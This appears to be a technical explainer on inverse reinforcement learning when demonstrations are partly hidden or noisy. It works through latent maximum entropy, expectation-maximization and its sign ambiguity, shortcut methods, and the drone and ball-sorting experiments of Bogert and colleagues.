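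The uniform distribution has the highest entropy on the two lines, ln 3 or about 1.099. A learner applying the principle literally would therefore conclude that the demonstrator has no preference and that the camera should see it a third of the time, when the camera actually saw it 2/7 of the time. The ban on independence is meant to exclude solutions like this. Wang and colleagues credit Radford Neal with the example that shows why they need it. If a sample of people's heights doesn't include their sex, a single bell curve with the labels "male" and "female" assigned half and half satisfies the constraints and has the highest entropy. But the ban doesn't help in the three rooms. An empty record leaves rooms 0 and 2 possible and a camera sighting leaves only room 1, so the hidden part depends on the record under every model, including the uniform one.

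### The term that makes way for a log-linear model

For a trajectory x with record y, the exact condition for a maximum is

−ln P(x) − 1 + η + θ·φ(x) + (P̃(y)/P(y)) × θ·(E[φ | y] − φ(x)) = 0.

Wang and colleagues drop the last term to get a log-linear model. They give no bound on the error and write only that "we could hope" the solution is roughly log-linear. Bogert and colleagues take the same step for IRL and describe the result as approximate.

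The dropped term is not small. Suppose the model reproduces the record frequencies, so that P̃(y)/P(y) = 1. The two copies of θ·φ(x) then cancel, which leaves

ln P(x) = η − 1 + θ·E[φ | y].

The right-hand side depends on the record but not on the hidden part of the trajectory. An exact solution that fits the records must therefore give the same probability to every trajectory with the same record. In the three-room example, that distribution is (5/14, 2/7, 5/14), with an entropy of 1.093, compared with 0.956 for the true distribution. A learner that maximised entropy in this way could never find a preference between room 0 and room 2.

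So the log-linear form makes the program easier to solve and, more importantly, lets a weight affect both the runs that the camera sees and those it misses. But a learner that assumes this form needs a reason other than maximum entropy to believe that the demonstrator's behaviour is log-linear, such as a theory of how demonstrators choose.

### Solutions as flat points of the likelihood

A log-linear model gives the three rooms probabilities in the ratio 1 : e^θ : e^(2θ), so p₁² = p₀p₂. The curve defined by this equation meets the two feasible lines at three points, where the weight θ is ln 2, 0 and −ln 2. Wang and colleagues draw the general case similarly, with a curve of log-linear models that can cross a curved feasible set more than once. When nothing is hidden, the curve crosses the feasible set only once.

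Their Theorem 3.1 shows that a log-linear model meets the constraints exactly when it is a stationary point of the likelihood of the records, where the gradient is zero. The proof uses the fact that this gradient equals the filled-in average minus the model average.

When the data are complete, as Riezler's 1999 thesis *Probabilistic Constraint Logic Programming* sets out, the weights that solve the maximum entropy problem also maximise the likelihood. Theorem 3.1 keeps less of this link than its wording suggests. It speaks of local maxima of the likelihood, but the proof covers every stationary point, and some of those are not maxima. A second derivative distinguishes them:

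∇²ℓ(θ) = Σ_y P̃(y) Cov(φ | y) − Cov(φ)

The first term is the average covariance of the features within each record, and the second is their covariance under the whole model. With full observation the first term is zero, so ℓ never curves upward and any stationary point is a best fit. Hidden data add a positive term that can outweigh the other. At θ = 0 in the three rooms, the feature has variance 1 within an empty record and 2/3 under the model, so the second derivative is

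5/7 × 1 − 2/3 = 1/21,

and the likelihood has a local minimum. At ln 2 and −ln 2, the second derivative is 16/35 − 26/49, or about −0.073, and the likelihood has a maximum. The weight 0 thus satisfies the constraints even though every other weight near it fits the records better.

### Expectation-maximization

The usual way to find a stationary point is expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps:

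- **E-step.** Use the current weights θ′ to fill in the hidden parts, and compute φ̂(θ′).
- **M-step.** Hold that average fixed and choose the weights θ that maximise Q(θ, θ′) = θ·φ̂(θ′) − ln Z(θ).

The M-step is the fully observed problem again, with φ̂(θ′) in place of a counted average. Its target is constant, so it is convex, and Wang and colleagues show that it amounts to maximising entropy under linear constraints. They solve it by iterative scaling. In the simplest case, where the features are non-negative and add up to the same total b on every trajectory, each pass adds

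(1/b) × ln(target average / model average)

to each feature's weight, which raises the weight of any feature that the model produces too rarely. They call the combination EM-IS. It doesn't need to finish the M-step, since any increase in Q is enough. Riezler's earlier algorithm made one scaling pass per round. On a small Boltzmann machine, a network of connected on–off units, Wang and colleagues found that four passes per round converged faster than one, and that both beat gradient ascent.

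To see why a round can't make the fit worse, write the log-probability of an occluded record as ln P_θ(y, z) − ln P_θ(z | y), which holds for any hidden part z. Averaging over z with the old weights gives

ℓ(θ) = Q(θ, θ′) + H(θ, θ′), where H(θ, θ′) = −Σ_y P̃(y) Σ_z P_θ′(z | y) ln P_θ(z | y).

The M-step never lowers Q. It can't lower H either, because H is the average of −ln P_θ(z | y) when the hidden parts z occur with their old probabilities, P_θ′(z | y), and that average is lowest when P_θ(z | y) equals those probabilities. The log-likelihood is the sum of Q and H, so it never falls.

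Under standard regularity conditions, Wang and colleagues prove that any limit of this process is a stationary point, and so a solution of the constraints. Which solution the process reaches depends on the starting weights, both here and in the versions of EM that Bogert and colleagues later applied to robot demonstrations.

### EM in the three rooms

Suppose a learner with the camera alone starts at θ = 0.5. In the E-step it puts e/(1 + e) = 0.731 of the unseen runs in room 2, which gives a filled-in average of 1.330. In the M-step it finds that a weight of about 0.517 gives a model average of 1.330. With this new weight, the learner puts slightly more of the unseen runs in room 2, so the filled-in average rises and the weight rises again.

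| Starting weight | After one round | After ten rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.304 | 0.762 | 0.693 (ln 2) |
| 0.5 | 0.517 | 0.629 | 0.693 (ln 2) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.517 | −0.629 | −0.693 (−ln 2) |

Subtracting 1 from the model average and from the filled-in average turns a whole round into one equation:

(e^(2θ_new) − 1) / (1 + e^(θ_new) + e^(2θ_new)) = 5/7 × (e^(2θ_old) − 1) / (e^(2θ_old) + 1)

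Each side of the equation has the same sign as the θ it contains, so the weight never changes sign. The learner ends at ln 2 if its starting weight is positive and at −ln 2 if it is negative. If the learner draws its starting weight at random from a range centred on zero, it has an even chance of inferring the opposite of the demonstrator's preference.

More data would not help, because the probability of room 1 is 1/(1 + e^θ + e^(−θ)), which is the same for θ and −θ, and the camera records nothing else. Unlike a harmless change of scale, this change of sign matters, because a robot that plans with −ln 2 heads for room 0, the worst of the three.

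A learner that starts at 0 stays there, because it fills in an average of 1 and the model's average is already 1. The fit at 0 is slightly worse than at either good solution, with an average log-likelihood of −0.6035 instead of −0.5983, a difference of 0.0052 per run. A set of 100 runs that matches the long-run frequencies is only about 1.7 times as probable under ln 2 as under 0. For 1,000 such runs, the ratio is about 190.

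Starting near 0 is also risky, because the weight grows by only about 7% per round there and takes about 33 rounds to get from 0.01 to 0.1. The first step from 0.01 is about 0.0007, so a learner that stops once the weight changes by less than 0.001 would stop immediately, with a weight that implies almost no preference. Progress is also slow near the good solutions, where each round closes about 14% of the remaining gap.

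With few runs, 0 may be the only solution, because the other two exist only if the camera records the demonstrator in room 1 less than a third of the time. Over ten runs, there is a 31% chance that the camera records the demonstrator there four or more times, in which case every starting point leads to 0.

EM behaves in much the same way on a better-studied problem, in which points come from two equally common bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters centred at μ and −μ, with no record of which cluster each point came from. *Ten Steps of EM Suffice for Mixtures of Two Gaussians* (2016) proves that, with unlimited data, EM converges to whichever of μ and −μ is nearer the start, and to 0 if the start is equally far from both. *Comparing EM with GD in Mixture Models of Two Components* (2019) describes an unstable point, similar to the one at 0, for mixtures of yes/no variables. The sign is the most important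 thing to get right in a reward, but it doesn't matter in the Gaussian problem, because nothing depends on which cluster is called the positive one. *Randomly initialized EM algorithm for two-component Gaussian mixture achieves near optimality* (2019) therefore aims to find the centre only "up to a global sign flip".

Making the rooms asymmetric does not necessarily remove the ambiguity. In the Gaussian problem, making one cluster more common than the other does help. *The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) proves that EM started at 0 then reaches the true centre, though starts on the other side may still end at a false solution. For the rooms, suppose the feature is 3 in room 2 instead of 2, so that the probabilities are in the ratio 1 : e^θ : e^(3θ). Two weights with opposite signs, about 0.278 and −0.839, still reproduce the camera's frequencies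 exactly. EM started at 0 now moves, but it always moves to 0.278, even when the demonstrator's true weight is −0.839.

Better records solve the problem. With the original features and the microphone that is right 80% of the time, ln 2 is the only solution. A learner that starts with a weight of 0 moves to about 0.234 in its first round, and a learner that starts with a negative one crosses zero on its way to ln 2.

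### Highest entropy or highest likelihood

In practice, people run EM from many random starts and keep one of the results, which can take a lot of computation. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2016) shows that for some mixtures of three or more well-separated clusters, the number of random starts needed to find the best solution with reasonable probability grows exponentially with the number of clusters.

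The learner also needs a rule for choosing among the results. The traditional choice is the solution with the highest likelihood. Wang and colleagues instead prefer the one with the highest entropy, in keeping with the principle they started from. Their Theorem 5.1 connects the two. At any solution, the filled-in average equals the model average, so Q(θ, θ) = θ·φ̂(θ) − ln Z(θ) is minus the entropy of the model, and

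log-likelihood = −(entropy of the model) + (average entropy of the hidden part, given the record).

In the three rooms, this is −0.956 + 0.357 = −0.598 at ln 2 and −1.099 + 0.495 = −0.604 at 0. The two rules would make opposite choices if the last term were the same for every solution, but that term usually varies, so they may agree or disagree.

Neither rule distinguishes ln 2 from −ln 2. The two models contain the same three probabilities in reverse order, so they have equal entropies and equal likelihoods. Bogert and Kothe later stated that the solution to their own version of the principle is unique. The entropy rule has the further weakness of ranking 0 above both values. Random starts exclude 0 from the candidates, because EM reaches it only from an exact start. But a cautious designer might have the learner begin with equal probabilities for all the rooms, which would make 0 a candidate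 again.

When the feature is 3 in room 2, the entropy is 1.036 for the weight 0.278 and 0.788 for the weight −0.839, so the entropy rule returns 0.278 whatever the demonstrator wants. That may be a reasonable way to break a tie, but the records don't support choosing one weight over the other, because the likelihoods are still equal.

The experiments that favour the entropy rule come from a different kind of problem. Wang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2003), in *Learning Mixture Models with the Latent Maximum Entropy Principle*, drew points in the plane from a known mixture of clusters and hid the cluster labels. They always fitted a mixture of three Gaussians, running EM from 300 random starts, and applied both rules to the results. They measured how far each chosen model's distribution of visible points was from the true one, using a divergence that is zero only when the two distributions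 are identical. They repeated this 500 times for each sample size.

| Source of the points | Rule that came closer to the truth |
|---|---|
| Three well-spaced Gaussians | Highest entropy, even with 10,000 points |
| Five Gaussians | Highest entropy up to about 1,000 points, then highest likelihood by a little |
| Three heavy-tailed clusters | Highest entropy, by more as the sample grew |
| Three Gaussians closer together | Highest entropy up to about 500 points, then highest likelihood by a little |

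They also tried both rules on measurements of 150 irises from three species, with the species hidden. They fitted the models to 100 flowers, tested them on the other 50, and repeated the procedure 100 times. The clustering error was 12.2% with the entropy rule and 24.5% with the likelihood rule.

Results on other models also favor the entropy rule, though some rest on very few runs. In *Boltzmann Machine Learning with the Latent Maximum Entropy Principle*, Wang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2003) fitted networks with five visible and three hidden units, using 100 starts and five repeats. The entropy rule came closer to the truth whether the real network had one, three or five hidden units, but they call these results "anecdotal". Wang and colleagues also report a larger test, on about 42 million words of newspaper text, in which the gap was narrow. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts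 text better, was 106 with the entropy rule and 110 with the likelihood rule (both with a penalty on large weights), compared with 132 for a standard model.

The entropy rule probably does well on small samples because it favours smoother models, which are less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. But part of its advantage on Gaussian mixtures may not carry over to rewards. A Gaussian cluster can shrink onto a single point and drive the likelihood to infinity. The entropy rule excludes such a solution automatically, while the likelihood rule needs a special exclusion, which the experiments on Gaussian mixtures included. With a model of a finite set of trajectories, the likelihood can't become infinite, because no record can have a probability above 1.

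A more important limitation is that these experiments, except for the iris clustering, measure error by comparing distributions of visible data, so ln 2 and −ln 2 would both get perfect scores. The same limitation applies to the later proof of consistency that Wang and colleagues summarise, which covers any solution whose likelihood on the sample is at least that of the best available model. As the sample grows, such a solution predicts the records as well as a log-linear model can, but it may still be wrong about everything the records leave out.

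### Why a convex version of EM gives a trivial answer

Another way to avoid depending on the starting point is to replace the likelihood with a convex function, which has no false optima. Guo and Schuurmans explored this approach in *Convex Relaxations of Latent Variable Training* (2007). Their only criticism of EM itself is that it is slow. The multiple solutions come from the likelihood, so changing the optimiser would not remove them.

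Their first result shows a limitation of convex substitutes for the likelihood. Let f(q, w) be such a substitute, where q is a distribution over the hidden values and w is the model's parameters. Suppose that f is strictly convex in q and w jointly, and that renaming the hidden values, with a matching change to w, leaves f unchanged. Then q must be uniform at the minimum. If it weren't, some renaming would give a different point with the same value of f. By strict convexity, f would be lower halfway between the two points, so neither could be the minimum. If f is convex but not strictly so, there may be other minima, but at least one must have a uniform q.

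The three rooms have this kind of symmetry, because swapping rooms 0 and 2 and reversing the sign of θ leaves the probability of every record unchanged. One good solution puts 0.8 of the unseen runs in room 2 and has weight ln 2, and the other puts 0.2 of them there and has weight −ln 2. The midpoint between them has a share of 0.5 and a weight of 0. A strictly convex substitute that respects the symmetry therefore leads every learner to this midpoint, the only solution that fits the records worse than its neighbours. Ordinary EM avoids the midpoint only because its arbitrary starting point breaks the symmetry.

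Guo and Schuurmans avoid the result by not solving for the hidden values directly. For t examples, they use a t × t matrix M whose entry Mᵢⱼ is 1 if examples i and j have the same hidden value and 0 otherwise. Renaming the values doesn't change M, so there is no longer a pair of mirror-image solutions to average. They show that the fitting problem for a broad class of models can be rewritten exactly in terms of such matrices. They then make the problem convex by letting the entries take any value from 0 to 1 and dropping the limit on M's rank, while still requiring M to be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues). If the model has several hidden variables that interact, they have to relax the problem further. Finally, they recover a set of labels by grouping similar rows of M.

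They tested the convex method on eight networks of discrete variables, with 100 training examples, 1,000 test examples and ten repeats. They compared it with Viterbi EM, a variant of EM that fills in the single most probable value instead of averaging, run from ten random starts. The convex method had the lower test loss on seven of the eight networks. On the network where it gained most, its loss was 9.16, against 11.73 for Viterbi EM and 7.90 for training with nothing hidden. On the eighth network its loss was higher, at 2.78 against 2.36 for Viterbi EM, and they could not explain why. They did not compare it with ordinary EM, which they say tends to find better optima than the Viterbi variant. The method can't handle continuous hidden variables, so a learner would have to sort a variable like grip force into bands first.

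A more basic obstacle to inferring rewards is that a matrix of this kind can show that two unseen runs ended in the same room, but not whether that room was 0 or 2. Even if the learner correctly divided the unseen runs into groups of four fifths and one fifth, it would still have to determine which group had gone to room 2, and the two possible answers are ln 2 and −ln 2.

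## Shortcuts that keep the model out of the averages

EM refits the model at every round and can still return a weight with the wrong sign. Computing the empirical averages once, before fitting, would avoid both problems. Inverting the observation matrix makes this possible, but only if the sensor is as informative as the microphone. Researchers have tried several other shortcuts, each of which depends on an assumption that occlusion or noise often violates.

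### Dropping what the camera missed

The simplest shortcut is to discard whatever the sensors missed. Bogert (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications*, considers this reasonable when a few scattered entries are missing, but not when the same part of the behaviour is missing every time. With the camera over room 1, for example, discarding the empty records leaves only the runs that ended in room 1. However many runs are collected, their feature average is 1 and the fitted weight is 0, which implies that the demonstrator has no preference.

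The error depends on where the camera points. If it covered rooms 1 and 2, the kept runs would average 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3, and the fitted weight would be about 1.24 instead of 0.69. Dropping a whole demonstration also discards what the sensors did record. If the learner drops the delivery robot's trip B because its middle step is hidden, the average number of dock steps falls from 2/3 to 1/2, even though the sensors recorded trip B's dock step. The shortcut is sound if which data are missing is unrelated to what the demonstrator did. A camera that covered all three rooms but lost power on random runs would still give an average of 10/7 in the long run, with less precision.

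In the biased cases the learner compares an average over visible runs with a model average over all runs. An obvious repair is to drop the hidden runs from the model's side too, which replaces the model average with

Σ_visible P_θ(x) φ(x) / Σ_visible P_θ(x).

With the camera on room 1, each sum has one term and P_θ cancels. The ratio is 1 for every weight, so the gradient is always zero and the learner keeps its initial weight. This version is uninformative here, but it isn't biased. With the camera on rooms 1 and 2, the visible runs split 1 : e^θ under the model and 1 : 2 in the data, so the fitted weight is exactly ln 2. Extending this preference to room 0, which is never observed, assumes that the log-linear form holds there.

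In a task with many steps, a learner might go further and delete the hidden states from its model of the environment. Bogert warns that this distorts the inferred reward, because the demonstrator may earn its reward in those states or have to cross them to reach it.

### Matching features over visible states only

Bogert and Doshi (2014), in *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions*, keep the hidden states in the model and leave them out of the comparison. Their learner is a robot that wants to slip past two others patrolling a hallway, and it watches them from a doorway. The method spreads probability over deterministic policies instead of trajectories. For each policy π, it computes μ_π(s), the expected discounted number of visits to each state s, and requires

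Σ_π P(π) Σ_{s visible} μ_π(s) φ(s, π(s)) = φ̂_visible,

where φ̂_visible counts features only at the steps the learner saw. Osa and colleagues summarise the method as not considering occluded states and actions. That is true of the constraint, but the visit counts come from running each policy through the whole map, so a patroller's time out of sight still affects how often the model expects to see it.

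In the three-room example, the constraint requires P_θ(room 1) to equal the visible average, which is 2/7 per run. Empty records count because the average is taken over all runs, including those without a sighting. Two weights satisfy the constraint, ln 2 and −ln 2. The weight 0 satisfies the filled-in constraint but fails this one because it gives a sighting probability of 1/3.

So φ̂_visible is constant, but the learner still doesn't get a unique answer. Convexity required the same features on both sides of the constraint, summed over all trajectories. Bogert's thesis acknowledges that, in general, different weights can match the visible averages with equal entropy, and the program is not convex. The worst case is a feature that occurs only in hidden states, because its constraint is 0 = 0.

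The mismatch also stops working as a gradient. Suppose the learner follows the usual rule, lowering the weight when P_θ(room 1) is above 2/7 and raising the weight when the probability is below 2/7. Starting at θ = 0.5, where the model gives a sighting on 30.7% of runs, the learner lowers the weight and ends at −ln 2. Starting at θ = 1, where sightings are too rare, the learner raises the weight, which makes them rarer still, so the weight grows without limit. The learner never settles at ln 2. Bogert and Doshi avoid gradient solvers for a related reason. They say these solvers may fail to learn weights for features found only in hidden states, so they use the Nelder–Mead method, which needs no gradient, to look for a point where the mismatch is zero.

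The same region must be hidden in every demonstration, because the constraint has a single set of visible states. Suppose the camera watches room 1 on half the runs and room 2 on the other half. The visible average is then

1/2 × 2/7 + 1/2 × 2 × 4/7 = 5/7.

A learner that treats both rooms as visible throughout would match the model's full average to 5/7 and get a weight of about −0.44, which has the wrong sign. Halving the model's average in the same way would restore the weight to ln 2. But this assumes that the camera's direction doesn't depend on where the demonstrator goes, which is false if the camera turns to follow the demonstrator.

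Bogert and Doshi tested the method in simulated hallways and on real robots, using a small game to model how the patrollers get past each other. With long observation, the learner reached its goal unseen about as often as one that had been given the patrollers' policies. On the real robots, it succeeded on about 60% of runs when it watched for long enough, even though it saw only about 10% of the map. This is partly because one of the features rewards moving, wherever the robot is, so the learner can estimate its weight for the whole map from a short visible stretch of hallway. A learner without the game became less accurate as it saw more. At full visibility, it was no better than at 10%, because it then saw the patrollers' encounters and had no way to explain them.

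### Decoding each reading to its likeliest cause

With a noisy sensor, the learner has a reading for every run and can replace each reading with the state most likely to have produced it. This is normal practice in communications, where, as Bogert and Kothe point out, an engineer can space the signals far enough apart to make decoding errors negligible. The demonstrator's behaviour isn't designed to be easy to decode, so the learner's errors may not be negligible.

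Take the microphone that is right 80% of the time. If the learner has no reason to favour either room beforehand, it decodes "near" as room 0 and "far" as room 2. The microphone reports "far" on 0.68 of the unseen runs, so the decoded average is

2/7 + 10/7 × 0.68 ≈ 1.26

instead of 1.43, and the fitted weight is about 0.40 instead of 0.69. More data make the learner more certain of 0.40. In general, if a share q of the unseen runs ended in room 2, decoding puts the share at 0.2 + 0.6q. That is right only when q is one half, and otherwise it understates the demonstrator's preference between the two rooms.

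The method would still give the wrong weight even if the learner knew the true probabilities in advance. Suppose the microphone is right 75% of the time and the learner knows that four fifths of unseen runs end in room 2. For a reading of "near", the joint probabilities are 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 for room 0 and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 for room 2. Room 2 is more likely after either reading, so the learner decodes every unseen run as room 2. Each guess is the best available for its run, but every mistake puts a room 0 run in room 2, so the errors don't cancel. The average rises to 12/7 and the fitted weight to ln 4, twice the true value.

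A learner that knows the observation model can catch the error by computing the signals that the decoded distribution would produce. If 0.68 of unseen runs ended in room 2, the 80% microphone would report "far" on 0.608 of all unseen runs, not the observed 0.68. Bogert and Kothe make the general argument that a decoded distribution that can't reproduce the signals can't be the true one, and that its feature averages could be right only by chance.

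Bogert and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on many randomly generated maximum entropy problems. They gave the decoded states to ordinary maximum entropy and the raw readings to their own EM method, then compared each fitted distribution with the truth. The decoding learner's error levelled off even as readings were added. EM kept improving until it matched a control that had the exact long-run frequencies of the readings.

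### Estimating the hidden states once

A learner can keep the uncertainty in each reading without using the model being fitted, by estimating the probabilities of the hidden states once and never revising them. This is convenient when a trained classifier reads the sensor, because the classifier already outputs a probability for each state. However, Bogert's notes on uncertain data explain that those probabilities depend on how common each state was in the training examples. People often balance those examples on purpose, and the demonstrator may visit the states in quite different proportions.

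A classifier trained on equal numbers of recordings from rooms 0 and 2 gives room 2 a probability of 0.8 after "far" and 0.2 after "near". EM computes the same probabilities in its first round when it starts from a weight of 0.

| Treatment of the unseen runs | Share in room 2 | Average | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert the observation matrix | 0.800 | 1.429 | 0.693 |
| Decode to the likelier room | 0.680 | 1.257 | 0.396 |
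| Use the balanced classifier's probabilities | 0.608 | 1.154 | 0.234 |

The classifier's careful probabilities do worse than outright guessing. In effect, this learner has stopped EM after one round. The estimate would be exact if four fifths of the training recordings came from room 2. Bogert's correction is to divide out the training share of each state and multiply in the demonstrator's:

P(room | reading) ∝ P_train(room | reading) × P(room) / P_train(room)

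With the true shares, this gives 0.941 after "far" and 0.5 after "near", which average to 0.8. But the learner was trying to find P(room), so the correction makes the average depend on the model again.

Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012), in *Activity Forecasting*, brought noisy observation into maximum entropy IRL to predict where pedestrians in surveillance video would walk. The pedestrian knows its own position, and the learner has only the output of a tracking algorithm. Their model gives a path s and tracker readings u a joint probability proportional to

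exp Σₜ (θ·f(sₜ) + θ_o ln p(uₜ | sₜ)),

where f describes the scene at each position (pavement, grass, closeness to a car) and p is a Gaussian observation model. The tracker thus enters as one more feature, with a weight θ_o that training can adjust. In the microphone's case, with θ = 0, a weight of 1 gives room 2 a probability of 0.8 after "far", as Bayes' rule does. A weight of 0.5 lowers it to 0.67 and a weight of 2 raises it to 0.94. Training can therefore change how far the learner trusts the tracker.

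Kitani and colleagues take the shortcut in the gradient, where they subtract the model's feature average from a fixed average over the demonstrated trajectories, as if those trajectories were known. Bogert and colleagues object in their 2022 paper that the learned model never improves the estimate of the states, which may make the results wrong. They are right about the formula, but how much this matters depends on where the demonstrated paths come from. If people annotated the paths, the average is an ordinary count and there is nothing to improve, but if the paths come from the tracker, its errors carry over into the learning.

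The experiments suggest how much a learner in the second position would give up. On 92 videos from two scenes, Kitani and colleagues used the fitted model to correct tracker output at test time, with the start and goal of each path given. The average distance from the true path fell from 52.1 pixels to 1.4 for a cautious tracker that left many gaps, and from 19.9 to 5.3 for a stronger tracker that tended to drift. Using the corrected paths in the training average and refitting would have made the procedure close to EM. In his thesis, Bogert doubts that the model works when the demonstrator disappears from view altogether. The result for the cautious tracker shows that the model can at least fill gaps when both ends of the path are given.

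### When a missing reading is evidence

Sensors sometimes return nothing, and whether those failures can safely be discarded depends on why they occurred. Statisticians use a distinction that Donald Rubin drew in 1976. Data are missing at random if, given everything that was recorded, the chance of a value being missing does not depend on the value itself. Otherwise, the data are missing not at random.

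Suppose a camera covers all three rooms but fails on half of the runs that end in room 2, where the light is poor, and never fails elsewhere. Of every seven runs, it records on average one in room 0, two in room 1 and two in room 2, and it misses two. The recorded runs average 6/5, and a learner that discards the failures fits a weight of about 0.30. Yet every failure came from room 2. A learner that knows how the camera behaves can count a failure as a sighting there and recover the full average:

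(1 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 2)/7 = 10/7.

Usually the evidence is weaker. If the camera also failed on a tenth of the runs in the other rooms, the probability that a run with a camera failure was in room 2 would be 0.87.

The reason data is missing matters much more than the amount. Losing 90% of the runs at random leaves the long-run average at 10/7, whereas losing two runs in seven from room 2 more than halves the weight. The first camera in this example, which covers only room 1, is an extreme case of data missing not at random, because whether there is a reading depends only on the room. Dropping its empty records therefore gave a weight of 0, while the visible-states method, which keeps them in the total, could at least find the size of the preference.

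Even data missing at random can mislead a learner that drops incomplete demonstrations. Suppose the delivery robot splashes the camera whenever it crosses the wet patch, so that the next step is always missing. The gap depends only on the recorded wet step, so a learner can fill in the missing step from its model without modeling the splashes. But if it drops every trip with a gap, it loses all the trips in which the robot was seen crossing the patch and then moved on.

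When data are missing not at random, filling them in from the model is not enough either. Suppose a learner in the poorly lit example fills in each failed run with the model's own average m. A solution then satisfies m = 6/7 + 2/7 × m, so m = 6/5, the same wrong answer as before. The learner also needs the probability of a failure in each room, so the observation model has to include "no reading" as a possible record.

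The 2022 fugitive simulation has this structure because the tower misses more pings from behind a mountain range. A learner that discarded the missed pings soon stopped improving. Filling in each missed ping with its most likely location would be no better, because that location is the wrong safe house. The learner would then count visits to a place the fugitive was not trying to reach.

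## Filling in occluded behaviour with expectation-maximization

In 2016, Bogert and colleagues adapted Wang and colleagues' EM procedure to robot demonstrations so that a learner could account for hidden steps as well as visible ones.

### The algorithm

As usual in IRL, the learner knows the features and everything about the MDP except the reward. It must also know which steps or parts of actions it missed, and it assumes that a single reward explains every run.

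In the E-step, the learner lists every sequence of hidden states and actions that could complete each record, and averages the feature totals over these completions using the current weights. The M-step is ordinary maximum entropy IRL. The learner runs EM from several random starts and keeps the result with the highest entropy. Unlike the visible-states method, EM can handle gaps of any length that fall in a different place in each record.

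### Tracking a fugitive under the trees

The first test used the simulated drone. The fugitive moves through a grid of four columns and three rows, and each attempted move succeeds 90% of the time. The reward has three features: one for making a move, one for reaching a safe sector, and one for reaching a penalty sector next to the safe one. Each run starts in a random sector and lasts five steps, and the learner received up to 50 runs. EM used ten restarts, and Bogert and colleagues averaged the inverse learning error over 100 repetitions.

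They compared EM with two of the shortcuts: dropping the hidden steps, and matching features over visible states only. Bogert explains in his thesis that the fixed forest covered the last column of the map, which contains both the safe sector and the penalty sector.

| Hidden sectors | Dropping hidden steps | Visible states only | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Error falls, same as EM | Error slightly lower | Error falls |
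| Last column in every run | Error stays well above zero | Error reaches zero | Error reaches zero |
| Different sectors in each run | Not applicable | Not applicable | Error falls as runs are added |

With a fixed forest, EM was clearly better than dropping the hidden steps (p < 0.001) but had no lasting advantage over the visible-states method. The argument for using EM depends on the last row, where it had no competitor.

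The fixed forest was also an easier problem than the three rooms. The fugitive moves only up, down, left or right, so if it disappears from the third column, it must have gone straight across into the fourth. The learner can therefore tell whether the fugitive entered the safe sector or the penalty sector by which one it was beside when it disappeared. The learner needs its model of the fugitive's preferences only for the hidden steps after that.

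When nothing was hidden, the visible-states method did slightly better than the other two. Bogert attributes this to the short runs. A fugitive whose moves sometimes fail may not reach safety in five steps, which leaves a method that uses whole trajectories with no visit to the safe sector to learn from.

### Recovering a hidden grip

In the ball-sorting test, a person sorted 24 balls by colour. Six black and six white balls were hard, and six red and six green ones were soft clay. The learner couldn't observe how firmly the person gripped each ball. It inferred a reward from this single run, and a small robot arm then planned with that reward and sorted the balls itself.

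The reward had twelve features: one for putting each type of ball in each bin, and one for handling each type gently. The gentleness features were needed because the arm dropped balls more often with a soft grip. A control learner received the same demonstration with the grips filled in correctly.

| Learner | Sorted correctly | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping hidden parts | 23 | 1 | 11 |
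| Visible states only | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| EM | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Control that saw the grip | 23 | 1 | 0 |

EM could recover the grip from how long each action took, because gentle handling is slower on average. The durations overlap a good deal, so Bogert warns against labelling each grab by its duration. But the person handled six balls of each type, and the durations together give stronger evidence than any one of them.

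Suppose that 70% of gentle grabs are slow and 40% of hard ones are. One slow grab is then only 1.75 times as probable if the person is being gentle. If five of the six grabs of red balls are slow, the ratio is

1.75⁵ × (0.3/0.6) ≈ 8.2

in favour of a person who always handles red balls gently over one who never does. The weight for handling red balls gently applies to all six grabs, so the fit combines them automatically. The learner doesn't have to estimate how long each kind of grip takes, because the transition rule it receives includes this.

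EM and the control produced the same policy for every type of ball, from very different weights:

| Feature | EM | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Black ball in bin 1 | 0.1622 | 0.0002 |
| Red clay ball in bin 1 | 0.1033 | 0.0001 |
| White ball in bin 2 | 0.1879 | 0.0002 |
| Green clay ball in bin 2 | 0.1647 | 0.00006 |
| Red clay ball handled gently | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| Green clay ball handled gently | 0.0109 | 0.4991 |

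The other six weights are zero for both learners, and each set sums to about 1. The control puts nearly all its weight on gentle handling, while EM puts about 62% on the choice of bin. The absolute differences between the two columns sum to about 1.24, out of a possible 2. The two learners behave identically, but reading their weights as what the person cared about would give two different accounts.

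The weight for handling green balls gently is only 0.0109, which suggests that the right policy for them was a close call. Bogert and colleagues give the arm's chance of dropping a ball as 0.17 with a gentle grip and 0.11 with a hard one. With a bin reward of 0.1647, the extra risk of 0.06 lowers the expected reward by about 0.0099, slightly less than the gentle grip earns. The thesis gives chances of 0.10 and 0.01 instead, which raises the loss to 0.0148. A gentle grip would then be better only if the arm earned the reward for gentleness at more than one step. These estimates leave out discounting and the separate stages of each move.

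The table of damaged balls is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each policy makes one decision about grip for each type of ball and repeats it. The visible-states learner chose correctly for red clay and wrongly for green, so its five damaged balls all come from one wrong decision. The learner that dropped the hidden parts got both types of clay wrong. Neither learner could represent a step with only the grip missing, so both treated the whole step as hidden. All of these results come from one demonstration. Bogert and colleagues did not run the closest rival, a learner that labels each grab by its duration and then counts.

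### Sampling long gaps

Listing every completion of a record is practical only for short gaps. If the demonstrator could be in any of |S| hidden states and take any of |A| actions, a gap of t steps has up to (|S| × |A|)^t completions. The hidden column of the drone's map has three sectors and the fugitive has four actions, which makes 12 possibilities for one step, 144 for two and 248,832 for five.

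A learner that watches one demonstrator can avoid the list by using the forward–backward algorithm, which takes time proportional to the length of the gap.

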